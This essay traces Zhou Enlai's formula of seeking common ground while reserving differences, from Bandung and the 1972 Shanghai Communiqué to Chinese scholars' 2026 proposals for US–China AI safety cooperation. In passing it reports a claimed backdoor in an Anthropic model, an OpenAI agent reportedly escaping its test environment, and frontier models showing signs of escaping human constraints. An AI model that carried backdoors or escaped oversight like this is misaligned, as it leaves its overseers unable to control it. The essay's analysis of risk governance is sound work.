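# "Seeking common ground while reserving differences" in Chinese calls for AI safety cooperation

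## The origin and meaning of Zhou Enlai's formula

求同存异 (*qiutong cunyi*), "seeking common ground while reserving differences", is a formula of Chinese diplomacy under which states agree on what they can and each keeps its own view on the rest. Chinese writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to argue that China and the United States face some of the same risks and can act on them without first settling their disputes over values and political systems.

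The phrase goes back to Zhou Enlai, who was premier and foreign minister of the People's Republic of China when he travelled to Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955. His government was five and a half years old and had few friends outside the Soviet bloc. It had followed a policy of "leaning to one side", towards the Soviet Union. *New China's Foreign Policy Before and After the Bandung Conference* (Fang, 2025) argues that this limited China's room for manoeuvre with the newly independent states of Asia and Africa, which the policy implicitly placed in the Western camp.

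Zhou had already begun to move away from that policy with the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence: respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Partners May Have Differences, But They Seek Common Ground* (2022), he first put them to an Indian delegation at the end of 1953, with relations between India and Tibet in mind. China and India wrote them into an agreement on Tibetan trade in April 1954, and joint statements with India and Burma followed in June.

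### The speech at Bandung

Twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung from 18 to 24 April 1955. The American observer A. Doak Barnett (1955) reported in *Asia and Africa in Session* that, of the states invited, only the five conveners (Burma, Ceylon, India, Indonesia and Pakistan) and three others recognised Beijing. The conveners had planned for this kind of difficulty. Attendance implied no change in any government's diplomatic relations, and no decision would bind a government that did not accept it voluntarily.

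*Zhou Enlai's Telegram to the CCP Central Committee and Mao Zedong* (1955), sent six days after the conference closed, lists Iraq, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey as the delegations that attacked communism during the two days of opening speeches. They called it one-party dictatorship, described Soviet power as a new colonialism and accused communists of subverting other countries. The Thai delegates were also worried that China had set up an autonomous region for its Dai minority, a people related to the Thai.

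Zhou circulated his prepared speech on paper and on 19 April gave a shorter one in reply to what he had heard. The shorter speech, published in official English translation as *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (1955), is the founding text of the formula.

Zhou began by saying that his delegation had come "to seek unity and not to quarrel". Communists did not hide their beliefs, he said, but nobody needed to advertise an ideology at this conference. He found common ground in colonialism, saying that the great majority of the delegates' countries had suffered under it and were still suffering from it. This was a shrewd choice because communist and anti-communist governments shared this grievance, so a delegate could join in condemning colonialism without conceding anything about communism.

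Next he named two demands that China was holding back. It could have asked the conference to discuss Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's defeated Nationalist government was based, and China's seat in the United Nations, which the Nationalists still held. He said he had raised neither because doing so would only have dragged the conference into disputes it could not solve. But in the same passage he still asserted China's claims, blaming the tension around Taiwan solely on the United States, calling the wish to "liberate" the island just, and declaring the matter an internal affair of China.

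Zhou then stated the rule itself, that the delegates should "seek common ground among us, while keeping our differences". Their main task was to affirm the desires they shared. They did not have to give up their views, because differences of viewpoint were "an objective reality", but they should not let those differences block agreement on the main task. Zhou also asked them to do more than stay politely silent about their differences. On the basis of their common points, they should try to "understand and appreciate" one another's different views, a request that later summaries tend to drop. *Supplementary Speech by Zhou Enlai, the Chinese Premier, at the Opening* (1955) records the wording of the interpreter in the hall as "understand and attach importance to".

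In the rest of the speech, Zhou acted on that request by addressing three worries about China. On ideology, he said that communists led some of the newly independent countries and nationalists led others, but that both groups had emerged from colonial rule and could base friendly relations on the Five Principles. On religion, he said that communists were atheists who respected believers, and pointed to the imam in his own delegation.

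Zhou spent the most time answering the charge of subversion. He argued that China had made its own revolution without importing it and, because it opposed outside interference, had no wish to interfere elsewhere. Some delegates feared that Beijing would use the more than ten million overseas Chinese, many with dual nationality, as agents, so Zhou offered to settle the nationality question with the governments concerned. He defended the autonomous region that worried the Thais and invited every delegation to visit China and see for itself. He also accused the United States of openly carrying out subversion against China.

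Zhou's tone surprised people who had expected propaganda. The CIA's *Bandung Summary* judged that he had impressed even anti-communists with his "reasonableness". Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told correspondents that he had changed his view of Zhou but not of communism, according to press reactions in the UMD Digital Archive. That was roughly the result Zhou had asked for, and it was useful to Beijing. The historian Shu Guang Zhang, in *Constructing 'Peaceful Coexistence'*, argues that Chinese leaders wanted to present their country as a "normal state" and to take a leading role in Asia, and that they stayed confrontational towards the United States while conciliating their neighbours. In 1955, then, China offered the formula to Asian and African governments but not yet to Washington.

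### What the conference settled and what it left open

The delegates agreed less about colonialism than the speech suggested. Ceylon's delegate cited Soviet rule in Eastern Europe as an example of it, and nine delegations then moved to condemn colonialism "in all manifestations", including doctrines that relied on force, infiltration and subversion. China worked with India, Burma and Syria on a rival motion that only supported the independence of dependent peoples. Zhou's telegram lists Syria as a sponsor of both motions. Two days of discussion brought no agreement.

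The telegram sets out the three options for ending the deadlock. The conference could adopt wording loose enough for each side to interpret as it wished. It could put both motions on record and leave the subject out of the communiqué. Or it could admit in the communiqué that it had failed to agree, and describe both positions. The delegates chose the first option. The *Final Communiqué of the Asian-African conference of Bandung* (1955) declares that "colonialism in all its manifestations is an evil", without saying whether the Soviet Union practises it. Zhou was pleased to have kept out any unfavourable interpretation, though he noted that Turkey and Iraq went on stressing "all manifestations" in their closing speeches.

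This is some way from reserving differences as the speech described it. The communiqué used a phrase that each side could read its own way, so someone who read only the communiqué would not know there had been a dispute.

Elsewhere the delegates bargained more openly. Turkey and Pakistan insisted on a right of collective self-defence, which protected their alliances with the West. India, Egypt and China insisted in return that no country use collective defence to serve the interests of a big power. Both points went into the communiqué's ten principles, one after the other. To win unanimous consent, China also rewrote the Five Principles in its own motion, turning the first four into seven. It replaced "peaceful coexistence", which sounded communist, with "live together in peace", a phrase from the UN Charter. In *习近平在和平共处五项原则发表70周年纪念大会上的讲话*, an address for the seventieth anniversary of the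 Five Principles, Xi Jinping (2024) still presents the ten principles as an outgrowth of the five.

The delegates also backed independence for Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, called for a ban on nuclear weapons and a halt to tests in the meantime, and promised one another technical assistance. But they set up no permanent body beyond liaison officers, and the communiqué does not mention Taiwan. In his *Speech by Premier Zhou Enlai at the Closing Session* (1955), Zhou proposed that China and the United States negotiate over the tension there, adding that talks would not affect China's claim to the island. The question of China's UN seat was settled sixteen years later by majority vote rather than by consensus. The General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to Xinmin Weekly (2021).

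In his telegram, a report to his superiors, Zhou described the week as a struggle between two political lines that his own had largely won. The text of the communiqué fits his account at least on the colonialism clause and the defence principles.

### What the formula says

The formula is a rule for negotiating. The parties look for common ground, meaning matters on which they can agree and act despite their other disputes, and reach an agreement on them. They reserve their differences on the rest, so each party keeps its own view, remains free to state it, and does not make it a condition of the agreement. Zhou's original version also asked the parties to try to understand each other's views, though many later uses leave this out.

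The rule gives the parties no way to decide which class a question belongs to, and that can itself be what they dispute. Zhou called Taiwan an internal affair. The Five Principles bar states from interfering in each other's internal affairs, so on his reading Taiwan could not be part of any bargain with other states. A government that saw Taiwan as an international question had no reason to accept this. The formula lets states set differences aside, and Beijing relies on the Five Principles for its view of which ones other states must leave alone.

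The formula's meaning depends heavily on its third character, 存. 求 means to seek, 同 what is the same and 异 what is different. 存 means to keep, to store or to let remain, and English translators have rendered it in several ways. The 1955 translation has "keeping our differences", and the English text of the telegram has "reserving". The Foreign Ministry's 2022 article uses "shelving", while its undated history of the conference, *The Asian-African Conference*, uses "putting aside". Fang uses both "setting aside" and "reserving" in the same article.

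"Keeping" a difference means continuing to hold one's view, and perhaps stating it. "Reserving" adds a legal sense, since a party that reserves its position makes sure that signing now does not weaken its claim later. "Shelving" suggests that the parties stop discussing the subject. Zhou did shelve two agenda items at Bandung, but he stated China's position on both as he did so and answered his critics point by point, so "keeping" or "reserving" describes the speech better. The choice matters in practice because a partner who hears "shelving" may expect silence and treat China's next public restatement of its position as a breach of the deal. Xinmin Weekly notes that Zhou contrasted 求同 with 立异, "setting up" differences. He accepted that differences were unavoidable but objected to making them the business of the meeting.

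Other Chinese phrases have similar meanings, and writers in both Chinese and English conflate them with Zhou's formula. The oldest is 和而不同, "harmony without sameness", from the *Analects* of Confucius, where the gentleman lives in harmony with others without becoming like them. It describes a good relationship in which difference is welcome, not a way to reach an agreement. 聚同化异, "gathering common ground and dissolving differences", is a more recent diplomatic phrase with a more ambitious aim. 化 means to transform or dissolve, so the parties are supposed to work on their differences until these shrink. Zhou's formula doesn't commit them to this, so a government that would never agree to have its political system "dissolved" can still agree to reserve that difference.

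People associate the phrase 搁置争议 ("shelving disputes") with Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the late 1970s, who applied the idea to rival claims to islands and waters, especially those between China and Japan. It is usually followed by 共同开发 ("joint development"), which means that the claimants postpone the question of who owns an area and exploit its resources together in the meantime. The claimants therefore co-operate inside the disputed area, whereas Zhou wanted the delegates to co-operate on matters other than those that divided them.

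### The Shanghai Communiqué

Sixteen years after Bandung, Zhou applied the same reasoning to the United States. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, came to Beijing in October 1971 to prepare Nixon's visit. Both men began by admitting that their countries saw the world differently. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memoranda of Conversation, Beijing, October 20, 1971* (1971), Kissinger said that neither government traded in principles but that they had many "congruent interests". He also said that "we can agree to more than we can say".

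*Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) recounts that the communiqué took nearly ten hours of talks and seven drafts. Kissinger wanted to stress agreement and pass over disagreements, but Zhou wanted the disagreements stated and objected to the "untruthful appearance" of Soviet-style communiqués. Winston Lord, Kissinger's aide, later told China Daily that the American draft had made the two countries look like "instant friends or allies", and that Zhou proposed instead that each side set out its own position.

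According to the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013), Kissinger protested to the Chinese that no American president could sign their counter-draft, which called revolution the irresistible trend of history. The published *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972) contains almost exactly those words, but in a paragraph that opens "The Chinese side stated". Nixon therefore put his name to a document that attributed the opinion to China without endorsing it.

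That paragraph and its American counterpart come first, and in them the two sides disagree about Indochina, Korea and Japan. The text then notes "essential differences" in their social systems and foreign policies before turning to what they share. Both accept the substance of the Five Principles and want normal relations and less danger of war. Neither will seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, and both oppose any other country that does. They then state different positions on Taiwan. The People's Republic declares that it is the sole legal government of China and that Taiwan is a Chinese province. The United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintain there is one China, says it does not challenge that position, and asks for a peaceful settlement. Agreements on exchanges and trade follow.

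The English text of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué has no equivalent of the phrase 求同存异, but it follows Zhou's method more closely than the Bandung communiqué did. At Bandung, the delegates decided against describing both positions and chose an ambiguous word instead. In 1972, the Chinese and US governments described both positions and still reached an agreement, although they kept some ambiguity by using the word "acknowledges".

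The common ground came from each government's reasons to worry about the Soviet Union, not from the method. Burr and colleagues show Kissinger playing up the Soviet threat to strengthen Beijing's interest in the deal. Given that interest, separate statements let both leaders sign without appearing to have changed sides. The governments were still arguing about Taiwan fifty years later, but Lord remarked to China Daily that they were also still invoking the communiqué, whereas most disappear within weeks.

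## How Chinese officials and scholars apply the formula to AI

Two Chinese professors explicitly applied Zhou's phrase to AI in May and June 2026. Other scholars, most of them at a single research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, make similar arguments without using the phrase, and Chinese officials use their own wording to call for agreement across differences. Not all of these texts are examples of the formula, because the writers set aside different things, and some set aside less than the formula requires.

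### Two articles that use the phrase

Three days after President Donald Trump left Beijing in May 2026, the state-run magazine Beijing Review published *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao Junyong, 2026). Xiao, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, looks for common ground in law. Xiao says legislators in both countries have much the same concerns, including personal data, discriminatory automated decisions, the protection of minors and high-risk uses of AI. In Xiao's view, their laws differ in form but have broadly the same purpose.

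On this basis, Xiao Junyong proposes a long list of joint work, including risk classification, safety assessment, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), labels for AI-generated content, and mutual recognition of standards. On the military side, Xiao wants the two governments to prohibit the integration of nuclear weapons with autonomous systems and to open channels for managing the risks of drones and other unmanned craft.

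The phrase appears only at the end, where Xiao Junyong says both sides "should seek common ground while shelving differences". Xiao never lists the differences, but comes closest in an earlier request that the two countries respect each other's "sovereignty and development path" while they cooperate on training, infrastructure and open-source software. "Development path" could cover a political system as well as an industrial policy. Some of the common ground is also loosely defined. Xiao, who also runs a centre on technology and human rights, wants clearer safety thresholds so that nobody uses AI to violate fundamental rights. Washington and Beijing have argued for decades about what those rights are, so even this proposal for joint action involves one of their differences.

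In *全球AI治理三大模式急需走向合作与共振* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, economics professor Zhang Rui argues that the European Union, as well as China and the United States, needs 求同存异 because each wants its own standards to become the world's. In Zhang's account, the United States deregulates to keep its companies ahead, then offers allies a full package of hardware, models, software and standards that leaves them dependent on it. The EU is weaker in chips and computing power, so it relies on strict law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of revenue, and hopes that trust in compliant products will spread its rules abroad. China promises wide access to AI, especially for developing countries. Zhang describes China's motives more favorably than the others' but says all three seek "rule sovereignty", the power to write the rules.

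As common ground, Zhang Rui lists five points on which countries already agree:

- AI systems should be transparent, traceable and explainable.
- Governments should protect personal data, privacy and data security.
- Regulators should identify risks and sort them into levels.
- Bias and discrimination, including algorithmic bias, are unacceptable.
- The law should forbid misuse and illegal activity, and people have a right to know.

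Governments can hold these principles and still act very differently. The claim that everyone accepts regulation by level of risk is hard to reconcile with Zhang Rui's own description of American policy as placing weak or soft constraints on AI.

The differences Zhang Rui would reserve are the regulatory systems themselves, which cannot fully merge but can move in the same direction along three tracks. First, the three powers would cooperate where agreement is easiest, for example on safety standards for self-driving cars and the ethics of medical AI. They would also set up a whitelist of open-source software and a shared pool of patents. Second, they would help poorer countries with research institutes, training schools and cheap or free AI products. Third, a community of research institutes would develop technology to protect against AI risks that threaten human survival. Zhang Rui gives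 this last track two sentences. Most of the cooperation in the article is commercial or developmental, and ideology plays little part. The sharpest clash Zhang Rui sees is between the EU and the United States.

A contest over whose standards prevail is harder to set aside than a difference of belief, because when one party succeeds, the others lose. Zhang Rui suggests starting in narrow fields but does not propose a way to handle the contest.

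### Scholars who reason in a similar way

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who is now at Tsinghua, comes closest to Zhou's vocabulary. She spoke at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a summary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports her view that China and the United States should respect each other's "core interests and major concerns" where they diverge, and hold to mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. Peaceful coexistence is the last of the Five Principles. "Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it will not bargain, including Taiwan. The reserved differences are therefore much the same as in the Shanghai Communiqué, with AI as new common ground.

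Fu Ying described that common ground by recalling a 2019 discussion of AI safety in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She told them that if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, they would find a way to keep AI under control. If the two countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand.

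She did, however, treat the dispute over American technology controls as one of the safety problems that the two countries have to solve, rather than as a difference to set aside. She said that US efforts to block China's progress had poisoned the atmosphere, and she counted geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of applying AI and the risks of developing it.

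At the same event, Fu Ying disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, about 400 pages in Chinese, and admitted she had not finished it. Their disagreement was over open-source AI, meaning systems whose workings anyone can inspect. Fu Ying thought openness was the best protection because outsiders can find and fix faults, and said that secrecy at the big companies made people nervous. Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open systems, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in China's DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

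In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an article based on her remarks, Fu (2025) reports both his objection and his concession and keeps to her own view. This is a fair small-scale example of reserving a difference, but the difference was about safety. Governments that leave their values out of the talks may still disagree in this way about safety, the subject they chose to work on.

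Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua centre, sorts topics by how sensitive they are. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), published while Trump was in Beijing, he suggests that the two countries could stop seeing each other only as competitors and become "co-risk bearers". Among the risks they share, he first lists loss of control over advanced systems, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. He also lists models that are hard to interpret or that state falsehoods, and the use of AI by terrorists, for biological weapons or for deepfakes.

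He places most military questions among the differences to be reserved. He argues that neither country will show the other much of its nuclear forces, and that checking whether each is keeping an agreement is another obstacle. He proposes that they build on the principle they already share, that humans must control nuclear weapons, and persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Four days later, Xiao Junyong listed a ban on linking nuclear weapons to autonomous systems among the most urgent tasks. The two bans are not identical, but he and Xiao clearly disagree about how much of the nuclear question is ready for agreement.

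By September, Sun Chenghao had also accounted for technology controls, separating competition over chips, computing power and export controls from shared risks in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He proposed practical arrangements only for the shared risks. Officials would decide which departments are responsible and which incidents they must report to the other side. These arrangements do not depend on an end to export controls, so Sun applies Zhou's method more cleanly than Fu Ying does.

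Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, sets aside distrust and does not mention values or political systems. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026), first published in the American magazine Foreign Policy, describes a summer of mutual suspicion in which American officials floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese vulnerability database also reported a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned Claude internally.

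She argues that such distrust makes communication more urgent. If an AI system gives a false warning or carries out an unintended cyber operation, the other government may have little time or information and could mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. She also points to an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open-source Chinese model helped contain it.

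She divides the common ground into three categories borrowed from the report that Bengio led. She sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests that the two governments name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions of advanced systems, she proposes a joint technical group to compare methods of testing and reporting. Systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on children and jobs, may be the least politically sensitive. For the work on incidents, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and then build a crisis mechanism.

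Her claim is weaker than her title suggests. She thinks progress needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and she asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. She criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while expanding its restrictions, and Beijing for calling for technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them. She also writes that experts need places where they can disagree openly and compare methods without endangering their future travel or their employers. This is the closest this literature comes to Zhou's request that the parties try to understand each other's views.

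### Different words for the risks

These arguments assume that both countries mean the same thing by a shared risk. CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster, raises doubts about that. It reports that AI specialists talk of "low-hanging fruit", the topics on which experts in both countries already agree. Xiao Qian confirmed to the broadcaster that two of these, a channel for communicating about AI incidents and work against misuse, suit China's interests. But the commentary also cites an old saying about a tree that bears sweet oranges in the south and bitter fruit in the north, suggesting that work on the same topic may turn out differently in the two countries.

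English separates "safety", which usually concerns accidents, from "security", which usually concerns attacks, while Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. Classifications of AI risk differ too. China's cybersecurity standards committee divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application and those that follow from its application. CCTV News contrasts this with a seven-category scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and says that Americans worry about catastrophe while Chinese worry about concrete risks in use. It wants the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as serious loss of control.

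The contrast between American and Chinese worries is too simple, since Sun Chenghao puts loss of control first among the technical risks. Definitions are a real problem, though, and experts have worked on them for years in Track II talks, which bring together people without official authority. According to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, and each institution has published three reports on AI terms.

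### What officials say instead

Xi Jinping gave the fullest recent statement of Chinese policy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) does not contain 求同存异 in its Chinese text. Xi called for a "consensus-based" global governance framework, AI that is always under human control, and measures against loss of control. He also said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and hoped that the world would appreciate and share the beauty of each. This wording is closer to the Confucian "harmony without sameness" than to Zhou's formula.

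Other official texts follow the same pattern. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that they should prevent the misuse of AI together and use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary published under the pen name that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, uses for its views on foreign policy, refers to "mutual respect" and overlapping interests. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) goes further than Zhou by expressing hope that the talks will "dissolve" (化解) differences over governance. Some officials may have applied Zhou's phrase to AI elsewhere, but on this evidence it is used mainly by scholars, while officials prefer "consensus" and "mutual respect".

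The Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 statement of how it wants countries to govern AI internationally, nevertheless follows the same reasoning. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, calls for broad consensus based on full respect for differences in national policy and practice. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated this condition almost word for word in July 2025 (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The common ground in the Initiative includes human control of AI, testing by level of risk, and joint action against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.

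Its other clauses settle in advance which differences the parties may reserve. Under these clauses, anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use a lead in AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. Every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system. The clauses thus treat the political differences that Zhou asked other delegates to leave aside as something closer to a right. This may be one reason officials don't use Zhou's phrase, since a government that reserves a difference concedes that there is something to dispute.

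By contrast, Beijing wants American technology controls removed rather than set aside as a reserved difference. The Initiative opposes ideological blocs, "unilateral coercive measures" and the deliberate cutting of AI supply chains, and Xi asked countries in July to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI. Washington defends its chip controls as a matter of national security, so it has good reason to want them among the reserved differences. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, finds that Chinese statements at the United Nations leave out surveillance, data governance and enforcement, and argues that this lets China promote global norms while keeping control at home. "Shelving" is the accurate translation for these subjects, because Beijing does not raise them.

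The same concern with sovereignty helps to explain why China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. UN membership does not depend on a country's political system, and most members are developing countries. The Initiative supports discussion of an international AI body within the UN framework. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, asked for AI that respects every country's sovereignty and culture, and for rules that do not let a few countries or companies monopolise it. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Ma said would complement the UN. Xiao Qian reports that some in Washington see the new body as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

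Talks between two governments fit less easily with this position. Sun Chenghao denied that he was proposing a "G2", a world run by two powers. On 28 September 2026, four days after Xi's meeting with Trump, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new US–China dialogue on AI, which looked closer to the American model, meant that China had changed its position. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports spokesman Guo Jiakun's answer that the UN should still be the main channel and that "at the same time" China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly.

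## Can states agree on AI safety while disagreeing on values?

The Chinese scholars who want cooperation on AI despite political differences argue mostly from examples and seldom spell out their reasoning. What follows is a reconstruction, which none of them has put in this form. For the kind of agreement they describe to work, four things have to be true:

1. China and the United States share some risks from AI.
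2. They can deal with those risks without settling their disputes over values.
3. Both sides mean the same thing by the words they agree on.
4. Each can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

These claims only have to hold for the issue the two governments are trying to agree on, not for AI as a whole, so the argument could succeed for biological weapons and fail for military drones.

### Agreement without shared values in philosophy and law

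Western philosophers and lawyers have worked on the same problem, and their ideas help show how much Zhou's formula requires of the parties.

The least demanding arrangement is a *modus vivendi*, which each party accepts because it suits its interests. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) called this a "mere" modus vivendi because it depends on circumstances that happen to line up and may not last. He wanted a firmer arrangement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious or moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. However, Rawls was writing about the citizens of a constitutional democracy, not rival states.

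The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Two judges might both rule that the police need a warrant to search a phone, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the police.

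Zhou's formula sets no condition on why the parties agree, so any of these arrangements would satisfy it. The Shanghai Communiqué was closest to a modus vivendi, since it rested on a shared worry about the Soviet Union. The formula also doesn't specify how detailed an agreement should be. The delegates at Bandung got around their dispute over colonialism by choosing vaguer language, and Zhang Rui's five points of consensus on AI are similarly vague. Sunstein's disputants instead reach agreement by getting more specific, until they have a detail they can act on.

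Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, but to a dispute among researchers rather than states. One camp worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other about what much more advanced systems might do later. Stix and Maas argued that both camps could support the same policies for different reasons, for example on military AI or disinformation. They thought this made sense when the practical problem was urgent and the underlying dispute was unlikely to be resolved soon.

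Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. They also warned that such a stopgap may end discussion before the parties find a better policy, and that careless drafters may end up with a principle such as "responsible AI development" when they needed a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas considered this last outcome the worst, since the parties would have stopped discussing their differences and got no policy in return. Governments are, if anything, more prone to it than researchers, because both sides can present a vague text as a success.

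ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, came closer to the Chinese argument. Drawing on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, they argued that countries need common rules for only some uses of AI, and can often agree on practical rules while disagreeing about abstract values. They cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement of this kind. The example is awkward because China, the United States and the other nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations.

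ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also addressed a 2009 objection by Wong, a scholar of information ethics, that norms every culture can justify in its own way may be too "thin" to have any moral content. They replied that a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than one with a single justification, provided that each party really has its own. Their example was human rights, which both Western philosophy and Buddhism can support despite their different views of the individual. The objection has less force for AI safety than for ethics in general, because a rule that no model may help someone make a pathogen has real content even though it is narrow.

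### Do China and the United States share the risks?

The most systematic evidence comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. Working in the original languages, they tagged 430 passages by type of risk or method of governance and rated how far the two countries overlapped on each topic. Two of them rated the overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently it had tagged the passages.

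| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
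| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps on risk concern the quality of ordinary products. On dangerous capabilities, the documents came quite close on chemical and biological weapons, but American sources discussed systems that copy themselves or evade human control far more than Chinese ones did. The American half of the comparison is also outdated because it relies on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded.

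The policy version of the study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely linked to existing tensions. Its researchers, based mostly in Britain and the United States, followed Zhou's method without using the phrase. The method finds the topics on which agreement is easiest, but Siddiqui and colleagues concede that these aren't necessarily the topics on which dialogue would be most valuable.

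Chinese official language on loss of control has since moved closer to American official language. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone.

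The essay gives loss of control over AI one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It later calls for firm red lines and for AI that always stays under human control, but it wants international cooperation to start with less sensitive topics such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Progress on those topics would do little to address the risk of a model escaping control, except by building trust for later cooperation. Beijing and Washington may therefore both fear losing control of AI but give that risk different priority.

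Experts seem closer to agreement. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian (2026) reports from Track II talks that many on both sides have similar worries about AI regardless of politics, though people who join such talks are more likely than most to feel that way. Her colleague Dong Ting (2025) is more sceptical in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* Dong notes that successive conferences have identified shared risks, but calls the result an "apparent consensus" that masks a paradox in how countries govern AI.

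### Can they keep values out of it?

Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that China and the US can share the science of AI safety while keeping their own laws and political systems. Both need to know how models behave, how to stress-test them and how to analyse an incident, and neither gains much by working this out alone.

States that disagree on values could still test an AI model together. Suppose American and Chinese testers want to know whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They write questions that an attacker might ask, put them to the model, and have biologists judge whether the answers would bring the attacker closer to a weapon. Neither government wants the model to help an attacker, and the biologists can judge the answers without agreeing about democracy.

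Differences in values become a problem if the testers also say whether the model is "safe". China's 2024 standard for generative AI, TC260-003, counts content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, as a safety risk, and so does the national standard that followed it in 2025, GB/T 45654. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese tests focused less than American ones on capabilities relevant to national security and more on politically sensitive content. A model that refused to help with pathogens but wrote essays against one-party rule could pass an American test and fail a Chinese one. The testers can avoid this disagreement by publishing a separate result for each risk instead of an overall verdict.

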